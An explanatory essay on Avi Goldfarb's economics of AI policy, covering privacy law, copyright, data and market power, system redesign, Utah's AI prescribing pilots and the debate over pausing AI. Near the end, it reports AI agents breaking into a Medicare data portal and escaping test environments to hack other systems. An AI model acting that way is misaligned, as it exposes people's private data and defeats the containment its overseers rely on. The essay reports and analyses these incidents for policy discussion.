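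Agrawal and colleagues report that European banner adverts lost about 65% of their effectiveness relative to American ones. After a loss of that size, an advert that used to raise the share of people who intended to buy from 20% to 23% would raise it only to about 21%. The loss was greatest on general sites such as news, where advertisers can infer little about the reader from the subject of the page. A site about cars can still sell car adverts without tracking anyone. This pattern supports Goldfarb and Tucker's explanation that the law made adverts less effective by making them harder to target.

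But a loss to advertisers isn't necessarily a loss to society, since a reader who is less persuaded by an advert may be no worse off. The harm is clearer for news sites and other free services that depend on advertising. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that the law may have held back European rivals to Google and Facebook, but the advert study can't show that.

The downside of privacy rules is easier to see in health care, where Agrawal and colleagues cite two studies by Tucker and Amalia Miller. They found that US state privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24%, and that those records reduced deaths among newborns.

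### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, goes much further than the 2002 directive. Organisations need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and can face fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Goldfarb told the committee there was "plenty of evidence" that the GDPR, where regulators enforced it, had reduced innovation and hurt European software firms relative to American ones. He added that it had helped the largest companies, particularly in advertising technology.

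Several studies support Goldfarb on innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer new apps also mean fewer successful ones. The economists estimate that the drop in new apps reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. But their evidence relies heavily on timing, because the law affected so much of the market at once that they had no clean comparison group.

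Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng (2024) found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that two years after the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms.

The evidence that the law helped the largest companies is more mixed. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the sector Goldfarb singled out.

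Some of these drawbacks are also effects the law was meant to have. Data that a firm no longer stores can't leak, so the 26% fall in storage is partly a benefit. Aridor, Che and Salz found that the number of consumers visible to a firm that collects data from online travel sites fell by about 12.5%, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse tracking. The consumers who remained were easier to follow over time, so the firm lost less than that figure suggests.

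Tracking can also seriously harm people. Bian, Pagel, Raval and Tang studied Apple's 2021 rule that apps must ask before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. They found that a 10% higher share of Apple users in a US postcode led to about 3% fewer complaints of financial fraud. This was a company's rule, not a law, but studies that count apps and advertising revenue would miss a benefit like this.

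Goldfarb's argument about trust depends on the kind of rule a government chooses. Miller and Tucker (2018) compared US state laws on genetic privacy. Laws that gave patients control over who else could see their results encouraged people to take genetic tests, while laws that required formal consent discouraged them. A firm can also earn trust without a law, and Agrawal and colleagues mention Apple as one that invested in privacy with no sign of harm to its business. But customers can rarely check what a firm does with their data, so a law that makes privacy promises believable may help an unknown start-up more than it would help Apple.

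### Start-ups and Bill C-27

Goldfarb thought Bill C-27 struck this balance well. He told the committee that its drafters had clearly considered small firms and that it was friendlier to innovation than the GDPR.

Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer who testified alongside Goldfarb, was less sure about that comparison. He said the GDPR had been a success after a rough start, and that it gave firms more room to use data without consent when they had a legitimate interest in doing so. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, worried that the bill already gave firms too much room, because a firm could rely on such an interest if it outweighed the harm to the person. Goldfarb replied that it was good to recognise the trade-off explicitly.

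He wanted some changes, including to the rule that a firm must pay for an audit even if the audit finds nothing wrong. He said that for a start-up at the Creative Destruction Lab, the expense "may very well kill the company", and proposed that the government cover reasonable costs when a firm is cleared. He described ordering audits as a power of the Privacy Commissioner, but the clause was in the AI act, which gave the power to the minister and required reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. That requirement made a baseless audit less likely, though an innocent start-up could still have received a bill it couldn't pay.

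Another member asked about exempting small businesses from some paperwork. Goldfarb warned that a threshold based on the number of employees discourages businesses from growing. If the rules cost $100,000 a year and start at 50 employees, hiring the fiftieth employee costs a firm $100,000 a year on top of the salary. France has many labour rules that start at 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that French firms cluster just below that number.

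Guilmain suggested basing the duties on how much data a firm holds and how sensitive it is. A convenience store would then have few duties, while a 20-person company building AI from biometric data would have many. This seems better than counting employees. It would also give firms a reason to hold less sensitive data, which is much more useful than a reason to hire fewer people.

Goldfarb also objected to the bill's definition of AI. The bill listed genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning, then added any "other technique" used to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. He pointed out that this covered regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a relationship to data, and perhaps even an average. An employer who automatically advanced every applicant with an above-average test score would be running an AI system. He proposed writing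 "another AI technique" instead, which would let the definition change with the technology without regulating centuries-old methods.

But that defines AI by using the word "AI", so courts would still have to decide what counts. It might also wrongly exempt simple scoring rules, which can reject good applicants unfairly, just as neural networks can. The act's main duties applied only to high-impact uses, and the employer in Goldfarb's example is making hiring decisions, one of the uses the government wanted to cover.

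### Copyright

Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois member, asked how the AI act could better protect artists. Goldfarb answered that the act didn't address copyright. He thought clear copyright rules would help, whatever they turned out to be, because without them developers struggle to build AI systems and copyright owners struggle to get paid.

Goldfarb wanted the law to protect artists from deliberate imitation. If someone asks an AI for a song in the style of The Tragically Hip, a Canadian rock band, he said, the result seems related to the band's copyright. But an AI asked for something that rhymes draws on a vast number of works, and paying everyone who ever wrote a rhyme would be "quite a nightmare". He added that people also learn from what they read, and owe the author nothing when it influences their writing years later.

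Goldfarb also described a poet who had used AI to write poems that he found amazing. She was able to copyright her work, while the poets whose work had gone into the system got nothing from it. He told the story to show why artists benefit from open access to these tools, but the other poets could use it to argue that they were treated unfairly.

His distinction doesn't fit copyright law very well. Copyright generally protects particular works, such as a lyric or a recording, but not style, so a new song that merely sounds like The Tragically Hip may be legal. Copying the band's lyrics to train a model could be illegal even if the model never imitates the band.

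Many creators object to having their work copied to train AI. Canada's government was consulting on copyright and generative AI when Goldfarb testified. In that consultation, creators' groups asked for consent, credit and compensation, while technology companies wanted a copyright exception for training.

Creators can also be paid without anyone tracing each output to its sources. Canada charges a levy on blank CDs to compensate for home copying, and a collective divides the money using samples of airplay and sales. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement didn't require calculating how much the model had learned from each book. Such payments are imprecise, but they avoid most of the nightmare Goldfarb described.

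In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about Goldfarb's comparison with human learning. William Alsup, in the case against Anthropic, likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books. He ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce a huge number of competing works. Meta still won, because the authors suing it had not shown that such works damaged the market for their books.

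Chhabria's point is stronger. Society can let people learn from books for free partly because each person writes slowly. Whether AI output displaces the originals is a factual question, and the answer may differ between romance novels and poetry.

Neither ruling binds other American courts or any Canadian ones, so they don't provide the clarity Goldfarb asked for. That November, a Munich court added to the uncertainty by finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

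### Does data create monopolies?

Goldfarb told the committee that there is a statistical reason to doubt that the firm with the most data would become impossible to catch, even if data makes AI better. Data on one more person teaches you a lot when you have data on ten people, but hardly anything when you have data on a million.

This follows because statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Suppose a firm wants to know what share of its customers like a film, and the true share is about half. Its typical error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 ratings, 0.25 points with 40,000, and 0.125 points with 160,000. In these examples, a rival with a quarter of the data has twice the error, but the difference is at most 0.25 points.

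But an accuracy lead of a quarter of a point could win a product most of the market. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the new users then supply more data, which keeps the product ahead. Each additional piece of data can therefore add more profit than the last, even as it adds less accuracy.

The square-root rule also applies to each question separately, and large firms see more questions. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, he noted that it received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Of the distinct phrases that people typed into Google and Microsoft's Bing in one comparison, 93% appeared only on Google. For a rare query, Google may have ten examples while Bing has none, so extra data is still very valuable. In 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

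Goldfarb thought regulators should watch other sources of market power. AI requires a lot of computing power, so a monopoly in cloud services would impede innovation, and a company that dominated online media would have unusual access to information about users. He thought regulators should address this through vigorous antitrust enforcement rather than privacy law.

He made a similar point about President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In PYMNTS's *Throttle AI Innovation at Productivity's Peril, Says AI Expert*, he praised its emphasis on competition, because innovation could suffer if only a couple of companies develop AI. He also warned that regulation can make it hard for start-ups to compete. The order's reporting duties for model developers applied only above a very high threshold of computing power, so few start-ups would have had to report. President Trump revoked the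 order in January 2025.

The market leader has since changed, but the market hasn't become much less concentrated. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. The three companies' combined share had risen from 69% to 88%. OpenAI's early lead in users evidently didn't keep rivals out of this market, and Anthropic had the backing of Amazon and Google, two of the largest cloud providers. This fits Goldfarb's view that computing may matter more than data.

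In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues also discussed whether pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms, but called this speculative. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) have since shown that, in simulated markets, pricing agents built on language models can quickly settle on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Antitrust law usually requires evidence of an agreement, so stronger enforcement of existing rules might not be enough.

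### Did Goldfarb change his mind about Bill C-27?

Goldfarb told Parliament in 2023 that Bill C-27 was balanced. The summary of a 2025 podcast episode, Business Data Lab's *AI at the Margins*, lists among its topics "the risks of overregulation, particularly with laws like Bill C-27", which might suggest that he thought the bill went too far.

The transcript of the episode, from Business Data Lab's *Canada's Economy, Explained*, doesn't support that summary. Goldfarb said he was "really encouraged" when he read the AI act, because everything in it rested on the idea that a human is responsible. He again complained that the definition might include an average, but acknowledged that reasonable people might not enforce it that way.

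In a different answer, about provincial and federal investment in AI, Goldfarb worried that new layers of bureaucracy would make AI too much trouble to use in health care, education and finance. He didn't name Bill C-27. He preferred the American approach of enforcing existing laws and protecting competition without requiring approvals, and acknowledged that European academics tend to think the opposite. He still wanted Canada to pass a law making a human responsible for every AI action.

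### Canadian law in 2026

Bill C-27 had already died by the time of that interview. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada's AI task force is split* that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, has suggested he won't bring back the AI act wholesale, and that his advisers disagree about what should replace it. Industry members mostly preferred existing laws or voluntary standards, while academics wanted new legislation. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the national AI strategy favours targeted laws over a general AI statute.

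Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace the federal privacy law for businesses. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, set rules on automated decisions, and impose fines for the most serious offences of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater (Gowling WLG). The bill was still before Parliament in September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

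The new bill has some advantages by the standards Goldfarb used in 2023. Baker McKenzie (2026) expects it to give firms more flexibility over consent, but also more compliance duties and a more interventionist regulator. Canada also has no AI act, so there is no broad definition under which calculating an average could count as a regulated AI system. But Canada still lacks the general rule he most wanted, which would make a person responsible for each AI system.

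The bill could also leave firms uncertain for years. It would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new five-member Digital Safety Commission, a change that law professor Geist (2026), in *Archive for June 15th, 2026*, calls unprecedented among peer countries. That commission depends on a separate social media bill, C-34, which was still in committee in November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Parliament Audit reports that the privacy law isn't expected to take effect until about 2030. Large companies can pay lawyers to follow these changes, but start-ups may have to design products without knowing how the new regulator will interpret the rules.

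## Experimenting with whole systems, and whether to pause AI

A start-up or a hospital that adopts AI has to decide how much of its existing work to change. In *Power and Prediction*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide uses of AI into three types. A point solution improves one step of existing work, and an application solution adds a new step. An organisation can adopt either without changing anything else. A system solution is worthwhile only if the organisation also redesigns the jobs, procedures or rules around it.

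### Factories and hospitals

The main example is electricity. Steam-powered factories kept their machines close to the engine because power was lost over distance. The first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with a motor and left everything else where it was. This was a point solution, and it saved a little on power. Giving each machine its own motor was an application solution. The big gains came when owners realised that machines no longer had to crowd around one power source, and laid out their factories so that materials went in at one end and products came out at the other.

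Goldfarb told the Technology Policy Institute in 2022 that people could see electricity's importance in the 1880s, but the median American factory and household didn't have it until the 1920s. He thought AI was at about the same stage as electricity in the 1880s, and hoped that knowing this history could shorten the wait to perhaps five or ten years.

Radiology illustrates what Goldfarb means by a small change. Radiologists used to dictate their findings to teams of typists. Software now does the typing, but patients get much the same service. Goldfarb gave three reasons why radiologists kept their jobs: no AI could make all the predictions they make from images, approval of medical technology takes five to ten years, and radiologists decide how their own departments work.

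An invented example shows why he expects much more from redesign. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes with each patient, including four on diagnosis. An AI that halves diagnosis time would let the doctor see 11% more patients. If nurses could use the same AI to diagnose and treat a third of the patients, the doctor would have 50% more time for each remaining patient. But this would require new training, new rules about who may prescribe, and a new way of paying for care.

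Goldfarb has also seen why start-ups often avoid such projects. At the Creative Destruction Lab, investors and mentors push founders towards customers who can measure the benefit immediately, which usually means replacing a person in an existing workflow. One AI tool for taxi drivers narrowed the gap between mediocre drivers and the best by 14%. Uber instead used predictions about routes and demand to build a different kind of taxi service, and became far more valuable.

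The theory is hard to test, though. If a hospital gains little from AI, someone can always say that it didn't redesign enough. Uber was picked as an example after it had succeeded, and plenty of ambitious redesigns fail. The comparison with electricity may also be getting weaker, because an AI agent that can use ordinary software and complete a whole task may fit into an existing office with much less redesign than factories needed for electric motors.

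### Rules written for the old system

Goldfarb and his co-authors ran into regulatory barriers during the pandemic. In the summer of 2020, about one American in a thousand had COVID. For everyone else, he argued, COVID was an information problem, because workplaces had to close only if nobody knew who was infectious. By September the group had decided that rapid tests could provide that information. But the tests were illegal in Canada at first. Then the rules required a health professional to take a sample from deep inside the nose, which was impractical for testing a whole workforce twice a week. The group took about a year to get past these and other barriers, including workers' reluctance to take a test that might cost them a day's pay.

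The same test can be poor for diagnosis and good for screening. Suppose it wrongly flags five in every 1,000 healthy people. If one worker in 1,000 is infected, then about five of every six positive results are wrong. That looks terrible to a regulator who judges the test as a diagnostic tool. But an employer who would otherwise send home all 1,000 workers can use the test to send home only about six.

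Other rules help a technology spread. Goldfarb pointed out that people were frightened of early passenger lifts, and that inspections are part of the reason people no longer think about the danger.

In this debate, "experimentation" can mean an organisation redesigning its own work to see what succeeds, or a regulator waiving a rule for a limited trial and watching the results (a regulatory sandbox). *Power and Prediction* argues mainly for experiments by organisations. According to Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the book identifies both private and public reasons for testing AI's safety before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration tests drugs.

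Agrawal and Gans have since discussed both kinds of experiment without Goldfarb. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes their advice that organisations run pilots and audits, because an AI's proposal can look persuasive on paper and fail in practice. They also discuss regulatory sandboxes, according to McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. In medicine, the two kinds depend on each other, since a clinic can't redesign its work around an AI that isn't allowed to prescribe.

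### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah has been running sandboxes of this kind. Its first AI prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of medication that a patient already takes. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, and the system refers complex cases to clinicians.

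In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and after that they check a weekly sample.

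Acne is a sensible place to start because most of these treatments are mild and patients can stop using them. The pilot also addresses the kind of barrier Goldfarb described, since rules that reserve prescribing for clinicians would otherwise prevent anyone from learning how well the AI prescribes.

But these groups of patients may be too small to reveal rare, serious mistakes. If the AI makes such a mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one case is about 10% among the first 100 patients, 39% among the first 500, and 71% among Doctronic's first 1,250. The acne pilot therefore loosens oversight sooner, although its AI has to work out what is wrong with the patient and Doctronic's doesn't. Its milder drugs may justify this. A physician's approval also shows only that the physician agreed with the AI. To apply the human benchmark, Utah would have to compare these patients'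 results with those of similar patients who saw a doctor.

The pilot is also a limited test of system redesign, because it removes the doctor's visit but leaves the rest of the system in place. It can't show what would happen if clinics reorganised their staff around AI. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed playbook and urges caution, partly because similar pilots are set to follow the refill pilot.

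### Goldfarb on the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation.

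Goldfarb examined these questions in *Pause artificial intelligence research?*, a 2024 article in the *Canadian Journal of Economics*. He concluded that economic models leave no ambiguity about whether there will be jobs, little about long-run productivity growth if AI spreads widely, and a lot about inequality.

Goldfarb's slides quote a proposal by Korinek and Stiglitz about machines replacing people. Machines might compete with people for things in limited supply, such as land, and drive up prices until people can't live on what they earn. But people own the land to begin with, so if the law stopped them from selling it, they could keep living on it however expensive it became.

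This addresses poverty but not loss of control, because it works only if machines, or whoever owns them, obey property law. It also leaves out the many people who own no land, unless governments give them some.

Goldfarb thinks the economics of misinformation are more complicated than the popular discussion suggests, and that there has been little research on them. One possibility he raises is what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which listeners ignore all messages because they expect them to be worthless, so speakers have no reason to make them informative. Suppose voters act on a video only if it is more likely than not to be real. If the share of fakes rises from 10% to 60%, and voters can't tell which are which, they will ignore all the videos. The fakes will no longer fool anyone, but a real video of a politician taking a bribe will have no effect either.

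New verification tools could prevent this. Gans suggests storing historical records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that a forger couldn't pass off a new document as an old one. But a timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so it can't show that a new video is real. Goldfarb's slides also list motivated reasoning, meaning people's tendency to believe what suits them, and better tools may not help much with that.

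He ends his slides by asking whether AI will improve productivity a lot and, if so, which of the forces acting on inequality will be strongest. He also asks what happens when anyone can easily make fake images, sound and video, and how soon we should worry about market power. None of these questions is about losing control of AI, and neither are the main conclusions in his abstract, although he mentions existential risk there as one of the worries behind the letter.

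Neither the abstract nor the slides recommend for or against a pause. In a 2022 interview with the Technology Policy Institute, before the letter was published, Goldfarb said that a country that puts the brakes on AI will fall behind others unless there is a global agreement. This is a good argument against one country pausing alone, but the letter called for every major developer to pause, with governments stepping in if necessary.

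Goldfarb's own history of electricity also suggests that a six-month pause would do less harm than it seems. The letter's signatories wanted to stop the training of more powerful models, so hospitals and firms could have kept experimenting with the existing ones. If redesign takes decades and is what holds back productivity, half a year without a better model shouldn't matter much. A pause would do more harm if better models make redesign unnecessary or bring benefits of their own, such as new medicines.

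### Learning by using AI

Another economic argument against waiting is that we learn about AI's harms by using it. Its premises are that some harms appear only in use, that people can stop using AI if it turns out to be harmful, and that delay means giving up benefits.

Gans gives two examples of the first. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it. In schools, a short trial might show that AI demotivates students by making their work harder to assess, but miss the later gains from personal tutoring.

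Gans's model, which is not Goldfarb's work, has two periods and a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI. Wider adoption makes the planner more likely to discover any harm before the second period. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Full adoption in the first period then loses 0.2 on average, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, in which case the planner gains 1 in the second period. That expected gain is worth 0.63 today, more than the 0.2 loss, so full adoption is worthwhile if the planner can reverse it.

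If the planner can't reverse it, full adoption loses 0.38 on average over the two periods, and the best choice is not to adopt at all. At a 20% chance of harm, the planner would adopt fully if adoption is reversible, and go about 69% of the way if it isn't. (These figures come directly from the model's assumptions, because the formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebra mistakes.)

If researchers can find the harm in a laboratory, the planner doesn't need to adopt AI to learn about it. When adoption is also irreversible, an optimistic planner should wait for the laboratory results.

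Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, regardless of how much it uses the technology. They also assume that some sectors won't be able to switch back after a disaster, and that a more capable technology does more damage. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large, faster technological progress eventually becomes a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose from a disaster and a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

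In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening, and if it does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come has fallen only to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. Electricity also took about 40 years to reach the median factory, so this schedule might not be unusually slow. But private firms would adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage.

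Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society something, but leave that for future work. Their disagreement with Gans is therefore mostly about a factual question, and the answer may differ between acne cream and cyberattacks. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in which the regulator either allows a system's immediate release or requires a sandbox trial, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This works only if the regulator is prepared to withdraw a system that already has customers.

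None of this helps with a harm that nobody survives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. How long people should use it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Under one standard assumption (logarithmic utility), they should use it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, under either assumption.

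Jones describes these risk figures as "completely made up", so we can't use them to decide whether to pause. But the model shows that faster growth is a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction if people are already fairly rich, and that longer lives are a much better reason. In a second version, with a one-off risk, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halves death rates.

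Jones compares using AI with giving it up, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If a pause reduced the risk by even a small fraction of a percentage point, it could be worth a lot of lost output.

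### How the premises look in 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't find out until September. Reuters (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems.

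These incidents support the premise that some harms appear only when AI acts in the real world. But agents that escape from a test can hurt people who never chose to adopt them, so keeping a model in the laboratory doesn't guarantee that its harms stay there.

Reversibility looks weaker because a company can shut down an agent but can't undo a leak of private data, and a developer can't recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Gans also assumes that the planner can act on any harm it discovers before deciding what to do next. In the Medicare case, the government lost about three months before it could respond. Learning by using AI requires prompt disclosure, which companies may have reasons to avoid.

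Delaying AI still gives up benefits, but some of the people building it now think a short delay is worthwhile. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

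A 90-day wait is very short compared with the 40 years that electrification took, but if a company develops two such models a year, the waits could take up nearly half of its time. They would apply to the use of AI to build more AI, so hospitals and firms could keep adopting existing models. Someone who wants AI to spread faster, as Goldfarb does, could still support the waits.

### Has Goldfarb changed his mind about general intelligence?

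In 2022 Goldfarb told the Technology Policy Institute that artificial general intelligence would involve "a different economics", which he hadn't thought deeply about. *Genius on Demand* (2025), by Agrawal and colleagues, marks a partial change from that position, because it assumes an unlimited supply of genius-level AI and examines what happens to human workers. According to NBER's introduction to the forthcoming volume containing the paper, such AI is uncertain but important enough to analyse.

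In their model, routine workers answer questions by extrapolating from existing knowledge, and can't answer questions too far from it. Geniuses can work out new answers, at a cost that rises with the distance. When genius-level AI arrives, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Routine workers keep their jobs at first, because organisations are slow to change, but AI may replace them completely in the long run.

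According to the abstract, AI may replace all routine workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, but in the equations this can happen even when AI is much less efficient than they are. Suppose existing knowledge lies at the middle of a line of length 1, and routine workers can answer questions up to 0.4 away. AI then replaces all of them if its cost parameter is 6.25 or less. If the parameter for human geniuses is 2, AI's can be three times as high and AI still replaces every routine worker.

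The paper doesn't address loss of control. In its model, a manager decides which questions go to the AI, and the AI answers them. Goldfarb's 2026 paper with Gans, *O-Ring Automation*, is also about jobs. So he has started to analyse much more capable AI, but in these models people are still in charge of it.
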